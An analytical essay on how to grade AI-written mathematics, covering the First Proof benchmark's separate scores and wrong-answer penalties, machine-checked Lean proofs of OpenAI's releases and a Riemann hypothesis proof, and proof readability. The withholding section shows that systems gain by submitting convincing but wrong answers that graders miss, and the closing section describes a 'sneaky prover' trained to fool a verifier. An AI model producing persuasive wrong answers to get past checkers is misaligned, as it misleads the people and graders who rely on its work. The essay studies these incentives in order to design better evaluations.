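*The specialist answer.* You don't need it. The functions xⁿ(1 − xⁿ) converge to 0 at every point of [0, 1], but each has a maximum of 1/4, so the convergence is not uniform. The exact condition is Arzelà's quasi-uniform convergence: for every ε > 0 and every m, we can choose finitely many of the functions fₘ, fₘ₊₁, … so that, at each x, at least one of them is within ε of f. If f is continuous, some function from fₘ, fₘ₊₁, … is within ε of f near each point, and finitely many such neighbourhoods cover [0, 1]. The converse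 follows from the usual three-term estimate, applied to finitely many functions instead of one.

A grader can use one standard of correctness for both readers, and reject any answer with a major gap before considering helpfulness. The specialist answer's gaps are minor no matter who asked. Whether this particular reader can fill them is a question about helpfulness, which could have a rubric like this:

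| Helpfulness criterion | For the student | For the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses what the reader wanted to know (2 points) | Shows that convergence at every point can fail | Says whether uniform convergence is necessary, and what could replace it |
| Gives an argument the reader can follow (2 points) | Uses only first-year definitions | May use standard theorems and skip routine steps |
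| Has little for the reader to skip (1 point) | Contains no material from later courses | Contains no textbook introduction |

The introductory answer earns 5 points for the student and 2 for the researcher, who can follow it but learns nothing new. The specialist answer earns 0 for the student and 5 for the researcher. A long reply that contains both answers earns 4 for each reader, losing only the point for brevity.

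If the two readers are equally common, the long reply has the highest average, 4, compared with 3.5 for the introductory answer and 2.5 for the specialist one. A developer who maximises average helpfulness would therefore train a model to write the long reply, although each reader would prefer a different short one. If more than two-thirds of the people who ask are students, the introductory answer has the highest average. A model that first asks what the reader already knows can score 5 with both.

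### Three ways to measure the fit

To award those points, researchers can ask an expert to judge the answer by imagining the reader, ask the reader to rate it, or test the reader afterwards.

When evaluators judge helpfulness for an imagined reader, they must judge every answer again for each new kind of reader. With two kinds of reader, the two answers on uniform convergence need two verdicts on correctness but four on helpfulness. The extra judgements need not come from the scarcest experts, because anyone who has taught first-year analysis can say what will confuse a first-year student, even if they could not referee a research paper.

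The weakness is that the expert may imagine the reader wrongly. Experienced teachers disagreed about what a pupil needed in about a third of the moments that Zhang and colleagues studied, even though they could read the conversation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only teachers gave ratings, and that students may disagree with them about which replies are useful or caring. An expert could not tell from the wording alone whether the question about uniform convergence came from the student or the researcher. These evaluations should therefore state the reader's background and purpose.

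Readers' own ratings take no expert time, and readers know what confused them. But CheckMate found that users sometimes rate wrong replies as correct. Suppose the introductory answer ended with "so the limit is continuous only if the convergence is uniform". That is false, as xⁿ(1 − xⁿ) shows, but a first-year student would see a neat conclusion and might even rate the answer higher. An expert should check correctness first, which takes one verdict per answer however many people rate it.

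Ratings also may not show whether an answer suits one level better than another. In *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025), 91 novice and expert programmers rated answers that contained code. Explanatory comments made the answers seem more helpful, but the novices did not rate the comments significantly higher than the experts did. Comments may help both groups equally, or people may reward signs of a careful explanation whether or not they need it. A high rating doesn't mean that the reader learned anything, either. Gupta and colleagues mention a tool for generating programming examples that 77% of students found helpful, and point out that this doesn't establish better learning.

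A test can measure learning directly. After reading an answer, the student might have to decide whether the limit of xⁿ is continuous on [0, ½] and explain which step of the proof fails on [0, 1]. Test results can contradict ratings and performance during practice. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, in which access to AI without careful teaching design improved students' results on practice problems but lowered their later results when they worked without AI.

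The cost lies mostly in the number of readers. Suppose that 60% of students pass the test after one answer and 70% after another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each answer needs about

7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 350 students

Marking all 700 scripts at two minutes each would take about 23 hours and would show only which of two answers was better. A large first-year course could supply enough students, but many research areas don't have 700 specialists worldwide. Showing people answers that may be wrong is also an ethical problem. Gupta and colleagues had evaluators play the students to avoid exposing real ones to incorrect tutoring.

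A test would also be a poor measure of whether the answer helped the researcher. They may want only to know whether a limit is continuous and which theorem to cite, and could use the specialist answer successfully without remembering its proof a week later. Their own rating is more informative, provided they give it after trying to use the answer. They can probably also check the proof, so they are less likely than a student to be falsely reassured. But such a reader is also an expert, so each rating uses the expert time that evaluators are trying to save.

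## First Proof, October 2026: separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution

In the June round of First Proof, each research-level answer received a single grade for its mathematics, writing and citations. In the third round, in October, referees scored these three separately, and wrong answers could lose points.

### What changed after June

Citations had shown the weakness of the single grade most clearly. Before the June test, Gilbert expected that answers would have to cite everything properly. But most of the answers that passed had citation problems, and according to *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), several answers would have counted as plagiarism if a human had submitted them. Failing those answers, however, would have made the grades understate how many theorems the systems could prove.

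First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes the new procedure. Mathematicians submitted unpublished problems with proofs of at most 12 pages, up from eight in June. The organisers selected ten problems after a first round of refereeing. Five AI systems had 24 hours and one attempt at each problem. Thirty reviewers then met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October and scored the anonymised answers for correctness, exposition and attribution.

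Correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* explains that two or three referees scored each answer, and that an average of 0.5 or more counted as correct. A system that submitted nothing scored 0. According to First Proof (2026), the negative scores were meant to encourage systems to give no answer rather than an incorrect one.

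Requiring an average of 0.5 is stricter than requiring a majority vote. If two referees give an answer 1 and a third gives it −1, the average is only 0.33 and the answer fails. The third referee would have to give at least −0.5 for it to pass. With two referees, if one gives 1, the other must give at least 0. Referees who used only the two extreme scores would have to be unanimous to pass an answer, and requiring unanimity rejects many valid proofs. Intermediate scores make the rule less strict, but one firm objection can still fail an answer.

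### From nine correct answers to none

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered the problems directly. The other four systems were harnesses. ProofCouncil, which had also led in June, combined Astra with models from Anthropic and Google. MerLean used two OpenAI models, Anthropic's Siege used Claude Opus 5.5, and Humanize used Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Siege withheld answers to five problems.

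| System | Submitted | Correct | Submitted but not correct | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| MerLean | 10 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Siege | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Humanize | 10 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

The last column simplifies the scoring by giving every correct answer 1 and every other submission −1. The referees' averages were less extreme, but the column shows how a penalty can affect the ranking, since Siege finishes ahead of MerLean despite solving fewer problems.

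Every problem received at least one correct answer, and on two problems all the systems except Humanize received full marks. ProofCouncil missed only the problem on geodesic boundaries, which Astra solved with an average score of 0.67. Astra missed three problems, all of which ProofCouncil solved. If two equally good systems differed on four problems, the split would be three to one or more uneven in 10 cases out of 16, so the round is weak evidence that ProofCouncil is better than Astra.

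First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each improved by two problems since June. By the editors' official June count, ProofCouncil improved by three, from six to nine. The organisers may now be crediting ProofCouncil with the June problem that it could not answer because of errors in OpenAI's service, which would explain the smaller figure. The two rounds also used different problems, so neither figure measures the systems' progress precisely.

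Astra's ten answers cost $36, or about $5 per correct answer, and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888, or about $210 per correct answer. Humanize cost about $2,000 and made major errors in every submission. Reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. But ten failures are not enough to tell whether one open-weight system is closer to success than another. The next round, in January 2027, will include a separate test of how such systems fail.

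### When it pays to withhold an answer

Let p be the chance that an answer is right. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, the expected score from submitting is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is positive only when p is more than one half. Under a scheme with no penalty, such as June's count of passes, submitting never lowers the score, so a system has no reason to withhold even a hopeless attempt. If a wrong answer loses c points, submitting raises the expected score only when p exceeds c/(1 + c), which rises to 75% for a penalty of 3.

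Referees' mistakes can move the bar too. Imagine referees who recognise 95% of right answers but only 75% of wrong ones, and who always give 1 or −1. A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one −0.5, so the expected score is

0.9p − 0.5(1 − p)

which is positive whenever p is above about 36%. The harder a system's errors are to spot, the more it gains by submitting doubtful answers. A penalty therefore discourages obvious failures more than convincing ones, although convincing ones take experts longer to check.

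The system also has to estimate p. Only four of MerLean's ten submissions were correct, and none of Humanize's ten were, so both would probably have scored higher if they had withheld more. Siege withheld half its answers, and three of the five it submitted were correct. It may have judged its answers well, but nobody graded the five it withheld, so we can't confirm this. If all five were wrong, a random choice of five answers to submit would have included all three correct ones with probability 1 in 12. If some were correct, Siege was worse at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones than that result suggests.

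The incentive also depends on which number people report. The headline figure is the number of problems solved, which counts a wrong answer the same as a missing one. Siege comes fourth by that count and would have lost nothing by guessing on the other five problems, so a developer who cares about the headline still has reason to submit everything. Publishing the average correctness score next to the count, and counting unsubmitted answers as zero, would give developers a reason to care about the penalty.

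### What withholding saves

Thirty reviewers working for two days come to 60 reviewer-days, or about 1.3 for each of the 45 answers. At that rate, the five answers Siege withheld would have taken between six and seven reviewer-days. The meeting was no shorter without them, so the reviewers had more time for each remaining answer than the 1.2 reviewer-days they would have had with 50.

Much more reviewer time could have been saved on incorrect submissions. The referees found 22 of the 45 submissions not correct, and if these took as long to read as the rest, they used about 29 reviewer-days. Humanize's answers account for 13 of those. The total may be lower, since a referee can stop early at a major error, but even a quick rejection takes time that a specialist could spend reading something else. Astra's answers cost $3.60 each to produce, so the cost of generating answers does little to discourage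 bad submissions.

The right cut-off depends on how much work a proof would save. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right, takes R days to check, and would save a mathematician V days of work if verified. It is worth reading when pV is greater than R. A cut-off of one half is therefore right when a proof saves twice the time needed to check it, which is less than three days at October's rate. The mathematicians who proved June's Problem 5 spent four or five weeks on it. For someone who would save 20 working days, any answer with more than about a 7% chance of being right is worth reading.

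A mathematician with one problem needs one proof, but a benchmark's referees must read whatever several systems produce. A system that withholds its doubtful answers saves the referees work but may hide an attempt the mathematician would gladly have read. It could serve both by giving its estimate of p with every answer and letting them choose their own cut-offs.

### Correct answers with poor writing or missing credit

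The October scores confirm that correct answers can still be badly written. About a third of ProofCouncil's ten answers had negative average scores for exposition. Only one of the ten was incorrect, so at least two of the badly written answers were correct.

The same reasoning applies to citations, which the referees judged adequate in four of Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. Astra gave seven correct answers and ProofCouncil nine, so at least three of Astra's correct answers and at least two of ProofCouncil's had inadequate citations. Astra could search the web during the test, so its omissions were not due to a lack of access to the literature. ProofCouncil used Astra along with other models and checks, which may have helped it find sources that Astra alone missed. But with only ten answers each, the gap between four and seven could easily be due to chance.

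These totals don't show how many answers were good in every respect. If nine of ProofCouncil's answers were correct, seven had adequate citations and seven had exposition scores of at least zero, then anywhere from three to seven answers met all three conditions. Finding the exact number requires the scores for individual answers, which the organisers published, with the referees' reports, in a chart that has three coloured dots for each answer.

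Even with separate scores, referees have to decide which score a missing step should affect. A proof that omits a difficult lemma might be incomplete, badly explained or both. A referee following the lenient rule that Nie and colleagues wrote for First Proof solutions would lower only the exposition score, whereas one following June's stricter test for major revisions would lower the correctness score. A third might lower both, penalising the same gap twice.

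Bad writing can also lower the correctness score directly. A referee who can't follow a valid argument after several hours has little basis for giving it full marks. The correctness score may then partly reflect the quality of the exposition, which would make the two scores look more closely related than correctness and exposition actually are.

### Three ways to combine the scores

A single ranking requires combining the three scores. A small example shows what can go wrong. The problem is to prove that every finite group with an even number of elements has an element of order 2. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the symmetries of a shape. It includes an identity, e, which does nothing. An element's order is the fewest times one must apply it to get back to e.

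- *The clear answer.* By Lagrange's theorem, the order of every element divides the number of elements in the group. Our group has an even number of elements, so 2 divides that number. Lagrange's theorem therefore gives us an element of order 2.
- *The obscure answer.* Inversion is an involution, so |Fix| ≡ |G| (mod 2). But e ∈ Fix.

The clear answer is wrong because it uses Lagrange's theorem backwards. By the theorem, the order of every element divides the size of the group, but not every divisor has to be the order of an element. For example, a rectangle that isn't a square has four symmetries, none of which has order 4.

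The obscure answer is right. It pairs each element with its inverse, which leaves only the elements that are their own inverses unpaired. The group has an even number of elements, so the number of unpaired elements is also even. One of them is the identity e, so there must be another, which has order 2. A specialist would see this at once, but the answer doesn't define Fix or say why its last sentence finishes the proof.

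Here are some plausible scores, with two weighted averages:

| | Correctness | Exposition | Attribution | Equal weights | Half the weight on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear answer | −1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.23 | −0.08 |
| Obscure answer | 1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.07 | 0.20 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the wrong proof ranks first and the right one ranks last, below a blank page. Giving correctness half the weight fixes the order in this example, but no ordinary weighting fixes it in general. An answer that just passes, with 0.5 for correctness and −1 for each of the other two scores, should rank above one that just fails, with 0.4 for correctness and 1 for each of the others. This requires giving correctness more than 95% of the weight, which leaves the other two scores with almost no influence.

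A weighted sum can also undo the incentive to withhold wrong answers. With equal weights, a system that always writes clearly and cites properly, earning 1 for both exposition and attribution, would average at least 1/3 even if every proof were wrong, so it should submit everything. A system that scores −1 for both should submit nothing, because it would average −1/3 even if every proof were right.

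Similar problems arise in judging correctness alone when graders add up credit for parts of a proof. *PACE* (2026) evaluates an AI agent on research-level proofs, which its graders divide into checkpoints. Each checkpoint has two supporting claims and a central one, all weighted equally, so an answer that proves only the supporting claims earns two-thirds of the credit before any deductions. The graders decide separately whether the answer is a complete proof of the original statement. A missing intermediate claim counts against completeness only if the answer's own argument depends on it, so a proof that takes an unexpected route can be complete and still have a low score.

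The second option is to use correctness as a gate, rejecting every answer that averages less than 0.5 and ranking the rest by exposition. This rejects the clear answer and ranks the obscure one last among the correct answers, which seems right. It also preserves the incentive, because good writing can't make up for a wrong proof. The main drawback is that a sharp cut-off depends on two or three opinions. Astra's 0.67 on geodesic boundaries would have dropped to 0.33 if one of three referees had lowered their score by one point. A gate also discards clear failures that contain a good idea.

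Attribution doesn't fit well into either the gate or the ranking, because some failures matter much more than others. A missing reference to a standard lemma takes one line to add and hardly matters to a reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true. Copying another mathematician's central argument is more serious, because the answer is then not original, however well it is written. A journal could reasonably use attribution as a second gate, but a test of whether systems can prove theorems should report it without changing the number of problems solved.

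The third option is to keep the scores separate. This preserves the most information and lets each reader decide what matters, but it does not produce a ranking, so people who want one will make their own, usually based on correctness. First Proof's headline result is only the number of problems solved. The best default seems to be to judge correctness first, then publish the other two scores for every answer that passes. This gives people the simple count they will use anyway, and it cannot rank a persuasive but incorrect answer above a correct proof.

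### Clear to whom?

Specialists assign the exposition scores. The obscure answer might be clear to a group theorist, but a student who has just learned what a group is would stop following it at the word "involution".

A low score from a specialist is therefore more informative than a high one. If someone who knows the area can't follow an argument because it uses undefined terms or hides its main step, almost everyone else will struggle too. But a high score may mean only that the argument skips the steps that specialists like to skip. A low score given for excessive length is less informative, because material that slows a referee down may be what a less experienced reader needs.

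Grading several answers to the same problem may also make referees worse at judging how clear an answer is to someone new to the problem. There were thirty reviewers for ten problems, or three per problem, so the same few people probably read most of the answers to a given problem. By the fourth answer, they would know the difficulties and the likely strategies, and could follow a passage that would have baffled them in the first. Averaging also hides disagreement, because an average score of 0 can mean that two referees found the writing mediocre or that one found it excellent and the other unreadable.

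With separate scores, specialists could identify the correct answers and mathematicians from neighbouring fields could then judge the exposition. October's round produced 23 correct answers. If two such readers spent half a day on each, the work would take 23 days in total, none of it from the specialists, who are scarcest. Before giving a score, each reader could try to explain the decisive step in their own words, which would show whether they had followed the proof or only found it pleasant to read.

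## Proofs certified correct by machine but hard to read

The specialists in First Proof's October round could read all 45 answers. Two other events that autumn produced far more mathematics than anyone could read in time, so people relied on Lean for much of the checking. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis consisting of 17 million lines of Lean code followed in November.

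### Who has checked the October release

The 722 manuscripts concern 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it published manuscripts on roughly one in eleven.

A complete Lean proof accompanies 42% of the results. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), in which two computer scientists attack the release, counts 162 machine-checked papers, about 44% of the 372 problems but only 22% of the 722 manuscripts. By either count, most of the results had only a written proof. OpenAI warns in its notes on the release that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the papers on theoretical computer science and related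 fields.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. By 10 October, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. These counts are a minimum, because few people had read much of the release by then. OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it examined, though none was fatal.

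DeMillo and Lipton cite the withdrawals as evidence that the whole automated process is fragile, including the Lean proofs. That would follow only if a withdrawn paper had a complete Lean proof, and they don't show that any did.

Outsiders have also run some of the code. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 of the repository's 524 Lean projects, chosen at random, on a laptop. Reading the written proofs will take much longer. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton, who lists more than a dozen of the problems as ones he cares about, found at a glance that the write-ups "vary wildly in quality" and expects the checking and digesting to take months. Some can be understood sooner, though. Within days, Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems, and called both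 solutions deeply creative.

Some results also depend on others in the release. One 62-page paper argues that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new papers, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October. A referee who checked only that paper would have established that the result follows from the other two, but not that it is true.

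### Matching the formal statement to the problem

After Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, accepts a proof, people still have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the release.

A small slip can make a formal statement worthless. The twin prime conjecture says that for every number n, there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. If the formal version omits "greater than n", then p = 3 works for every n, and Lean will accept a very short proof. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal version omits "greater than 2", then 2 itself is a counterexample, and Lean will accept a disproof.

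So the error to check for in the formal statement depends on whether the result is a proof or a counterexample. For a proof, the danger is that the formal statement is weaker than the intended one. A stronger statement does no harm, because proving it also proves the intended one. For a counterexample, the danger is that the statement is too strong. Of the 372 results, 78 are counterexamples.

The amount of checking depends on how many new definitions a statement needs. One of the most striking papers in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function,

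ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This formula works when the real part of s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except s = 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part ½, which would mean that the primes are spread about as evenly as possible. OpenAI's paper proves a weaker result, that no zero has a real part above 7/8, but nobody had previously proved any such bound below 1. The written proof is 199 pages long. An expert can check the formal statement in minutes, because it takes nine lines and uses the definition of ζ from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which hundreds of people have built and reviewed.

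Statements about objects that Mathlib doesn't define are harder, because each new definition could contain a mistake. DeMillo and Lipton give the example of Euler's formula, which says that a solid with V corners, E edges and F flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century to define the solids for which the formula holds. DeMillo and Lipton conclude that the formal definitions for truly interesting theorems will never be confirmed as correct. The Riemann hypothesis is a counterexample, since experts agree on its formal statement though no one has proved it.

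### The Riemann hypothesis, certified in a day

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had written with Claude. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files and a four-page note that, according to Fukui, does not contain the argument. In the note, Alpöge said that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the proof, and that he thought it inappropriate to post an enormous unreadable document.

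Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. The statement goes through four criteria that Buzzard had published eight days before the release:

| Criterion | What people did |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is right | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
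| The code proves that statement | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched |
| The proof is valid | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the exported proof |

Much of this checking took only hours. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a log of checks that Sutherland ran with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. All the files had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release, and Lean's kernel had accepted every one by about 18:17. One independent checker then accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms and that his copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one. An altered library could have changed what the theorems meant. Claude Code and the model used to make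 the proof both come from Anthropic, but anyone can repeat these checks without Anthropic's software.

The first criterion had taken years. In Lean, every function needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib's ζ has a value at s = 1, where the actual function has none. Nobody chose that value; it follows from how the library defines ζ. According to Fukui, Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early formal version of the Riemann hypothesis depended on it. If the value had been zero, s = 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the statement now excludes s = 1 anyway. This slip could have produced a worthless disproof, but it could not have helped Alpöge, because a false statement has no valid proof.

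Alpöge's proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to ζ, and here the formal statements are the release's own. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines them clause by clause and finds that strict inequalities in two of them exclude genuine zeros. This is legitimate, as a simple member of the family shows. Leaving the even numbers out of the sum for ζ gives

ζ(s) × (1 − 2⁻ˢ)

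The second factor is zero at evenly spaced points whose real part is 0. Mathematicians don't count such zeros as exceptions to the hypothesis. A reader has to confirm that the inequalities exclude only zeros of this kind, because excluding any others would make the theorem weaker than it looks.

Another way to check a formal statement is to derive something from it that is easier to recognise. Sutherland did this using formal versions of two known equivalences. One of them, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, says that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when every whole number n ≥ 1 satisfies

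σ(n) ≤ H + eᴴ ln H

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28, and the right side is about 28.3. A mistake in the definition of ζ could not make this inequality mean something else, because the inequality does not mention ζ.

The remaining risk was a fault in the checking software. DeMillo and Lipton describe several such faults discovered in the summer of 2026. In one case, Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda both accepted an invalid AI-generated disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Nanoda also checked the Riemann proof, in under 28 minutes, so its agreement with Lean's kernel there is weaker evidence than two fully independent checks would be. The certification also rests on other checkers, and Fukui notes that two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

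The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which appeared about three hours before the certification, objected that no mathematician could confirm the proof "with full certainty". But referees don't offer full certainty either, as the refereeing of the Kepler conjecture's proof showed. It is harder to answer the association's other objection, that no human being can reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it. The people who signed the certification have taken responsibility for the theorem's being true, but on 21 November nobody could have explained to a student why it is true.

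### What an unread proof is worth

DeMillo and Lipton think this makes such a proof nearly worthless. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. DeMillo and Lipton now apply this argument to AI. They write that a proof people can't read conveys one bit of information, verified or not verified, and gives a graduate student no technique to use elsewhere. They also object to how much of mathematicians' attention 722 manuscripts take up. They challenge AI companies to pick one result, send someone to explain it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and let the audience ask questions.

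They are wrong to argue that a mathematician who accepts a Lean proof must trust the hidden reasoning of the model that produced it. The kernel checks the finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether the model's reasoning was sound.

Knowing only whether a statement is true can also be valuable. Many published theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a certified proof of the hypothesis would remove that condition from all of them at once. DeMillo and Lipton reply that the ideas in those papers were valuable anyway, and that nobody systematically goes back to delete the "if". This is fair about the ideas, but anyone relying on one of the theorems needs to know whether its condition holds. How much that matters in practice varies. Some fast tests for prime numbers are guaranteed to be right only if a version of the hypothesis is true, but Leech and colleagues think that removing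 this doubt has no practical value, because tests with a tiny chance of error are already fast.

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, make a more careful case for a similar view. They argue that being translatable into a formal system is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to do its job in mathematics. To show why it might not be sufficient, they recall Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that can determine whether any mathematical statement is true. Mathematicians with such an oracle would lose the search for proofs, through which they develop most of their methods and concepts. Their argument against necessity is that mathematicians have learned a great deal from proofs that were wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem had a fatal gap, yet Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang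 Haken built on its main technique when they proved the theorem in 1976.

Weatherall and Wolfson also say that formal proofs are generally not what justifies mathematicians in believing a theorem. Since they wrote this in February 2026, the Riemann hypothesis has become a clear exception. People believed it on 21 November because of the formal proof, since there was no readable argument. Weatherall and Wolfson's main point still holds, because the same episode shows how little mathematicians can learn from a proof that establishes a theorem beyond reasonable doubt.

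Fukui is more optimistic. The kernel checks the proof for gaps, which leaves people to choose the formal statement beforehand and explain the proof afterwards. Fukui calls the missing explanation an "understanding debt" and argues that mathematicians are better placed to supply that explanation when they know the theorem is true, because they can ask why a step works without having to check that it does.

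Even a failed formal proof can save experts time. Anyone who wants to judge Fukui's argument about magic squares can now start from the one unproved claim that everything else depends on, instead of having to read all sixty pages.

Events after the certification mostly support Fukui. On 25 November, a rewritten version of the Riemann proof appeared with 112,827 lines, about 1/150 as many as the original, and six kernels had accepted it by the next day. Three mathematicians proposed a Polymath project, a large open collaboration, partly to produce a proof that people can read. But the proof was still far from fully explained. According to Fukui, an early 265-page guide reduced the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

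There is reason to doubt that this will happen for most AI proofs. Few theorems are as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, and Fukui concedes that a guide to someone else's proof earns little credit. Tao, whom DeMillo and Lipton cite, worries that undigested machine solutions discourage people from looking for more illuminating ones. OpenAI may improve the incentives a little. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it promises to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results, and to improve the exposition and citations in future releases.

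The other reason is that experts can skip checking a result only when its certification is complete. They still have to check and explain the 58% of October's results that lack a complete Lean proof. DeMillo and Lipton's complaint about attention is strongest for those results, and Fukui's argument doesn't apply to them.

### Two measurements of readability

Mathematicians often say that AI proofs are hard to read, but few studies have tried to measure how they differ from human ones. Aryal examined one kind of waste in formal proofs. A proof that needs the same sub-argument several times can prove it once, give it a name and reuse it. Suppose that a sub-argument takes 100 steps, that the proof uses it three times, and that everything else takes 20 steps. Written out in full, the proof has 320 steps. With the sub-argument named, it has 120, plus about four for the naming. Aryal measures the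 saving in bits, where one bit means halving the length:

log₂(320/124) ≈ 1.4 bits

An author who names the sub-argument realises all of the available compression, and one who writes it out three times realises none. Aryal added up the compression that authors had realised in each collection of proofs and divided it by the amount available. He also counted the proofs whose named claims made them longer, usually because the proof used each claim only once:

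| Collection | Available compression realised | Proofs that are longer with their named claims |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 13% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 26% |
| OpenAI's release | 31% | 40% |
| AxiomProver's solutions to the 2025 Putnam competition | 30% | 67% |
| Gauss's proof on sphere packing | 14% | 50% |

Human authors revise Mathlib's proofs before the library accepts them, so the research projects are a fairer comparison, although there were only 11 of them. Part of the gap also comes from tools that fill in routine steps automatically but repetitively. Among proofs that didn't use such tools, OpenAI's realised 55% and Mathlib's 86%.

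The difference between 31% and 73% has little effect on length because most proofs contain little repetition to remove. OpenAI's proofs realised an average of 0.035 of the 0.115 bits available. Naming every repeated piece worth naming would save the remaining 0.08 bits, making these proofs only about 5% shorter on average. The saving for Mathlib would be less than 1%, and a reader would hardly notice either change.

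The measure also counts two sub-arguments as the same only if they are identical. Mathematicians shorten proofs far more by finding a general lemma that covers many similar cases, and Aryal's method can't detect when such a lemma is missing. The 150-fold cut in the Riemann proof suggests that reorganising a long proof can shorten it much more than removing exact repetition.

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* also studied proofs in ordinary language, comparing the citations in its AI proofs of Euclid with those in Heath's edition. The researchers numbered the 465 propositions of the *Elements* in order and measured how far back each citation reached. Book III has 37 propositions, so a proof of Proposition 4 in Book IV that cites Proposition 16 in Book III reaches back 25 places. The average distance was 111.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 86.3 for Heath, and the medians were 61 and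 38.

The AI proofs cited material from further back because they relied more on first principles. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates and other starting points, compared with 13% of Heath's. These are all near the beginning of the *Elements* or of one of its books, which lengthens the citation distances, but Opus also went further back when it cited other propositions. For Proposition 18 in Book V, Heath's proof argues by contradiction from three earlier theorems, while the AI proof verifies the result directly from the definition of proportion.

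The researchers expect long distances to make proofs harder to read, but they did not test this on readers. The effect may depend on the reader: a specialist who knows the later theorems would probably find it tedious to see them rebuilt from the definitions, while a student who hasn't met them might prefer it. Length is a more obvious obstacle to reading. Heath's proofs averaged 314 words, compared with 568 for Opus, 702 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 375 for GPT-6 Astra.

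Asking for a different style barely helped. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems to first principles hardly changed its choice of citations. Instructions may therefore be too weak to change a model's style, in which case the change would have to come from training.

### Training a model to be easier to check

An OpenAI experiment from 2024 did train models to write more legible solutions, and tested the results on people. Its models and problems are far behind today's, so it is now of historical interest, but its method still bears on how to get readable proofs. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, used school-level word problems and trained models in three roles:

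1. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. A larger model, the helpful prover, earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing.
3. The sneaky prover earned rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier found convincing.

The researchers repeated this over several rounds. In each round, the sneaky prover found new ways to mislead the verifier and the verifier learned to resist them, so the helpful prover could not succeed with solutions that only looked convincing. The idea was that a solution simple enough for a weak model to check would also be easier for a person to check.

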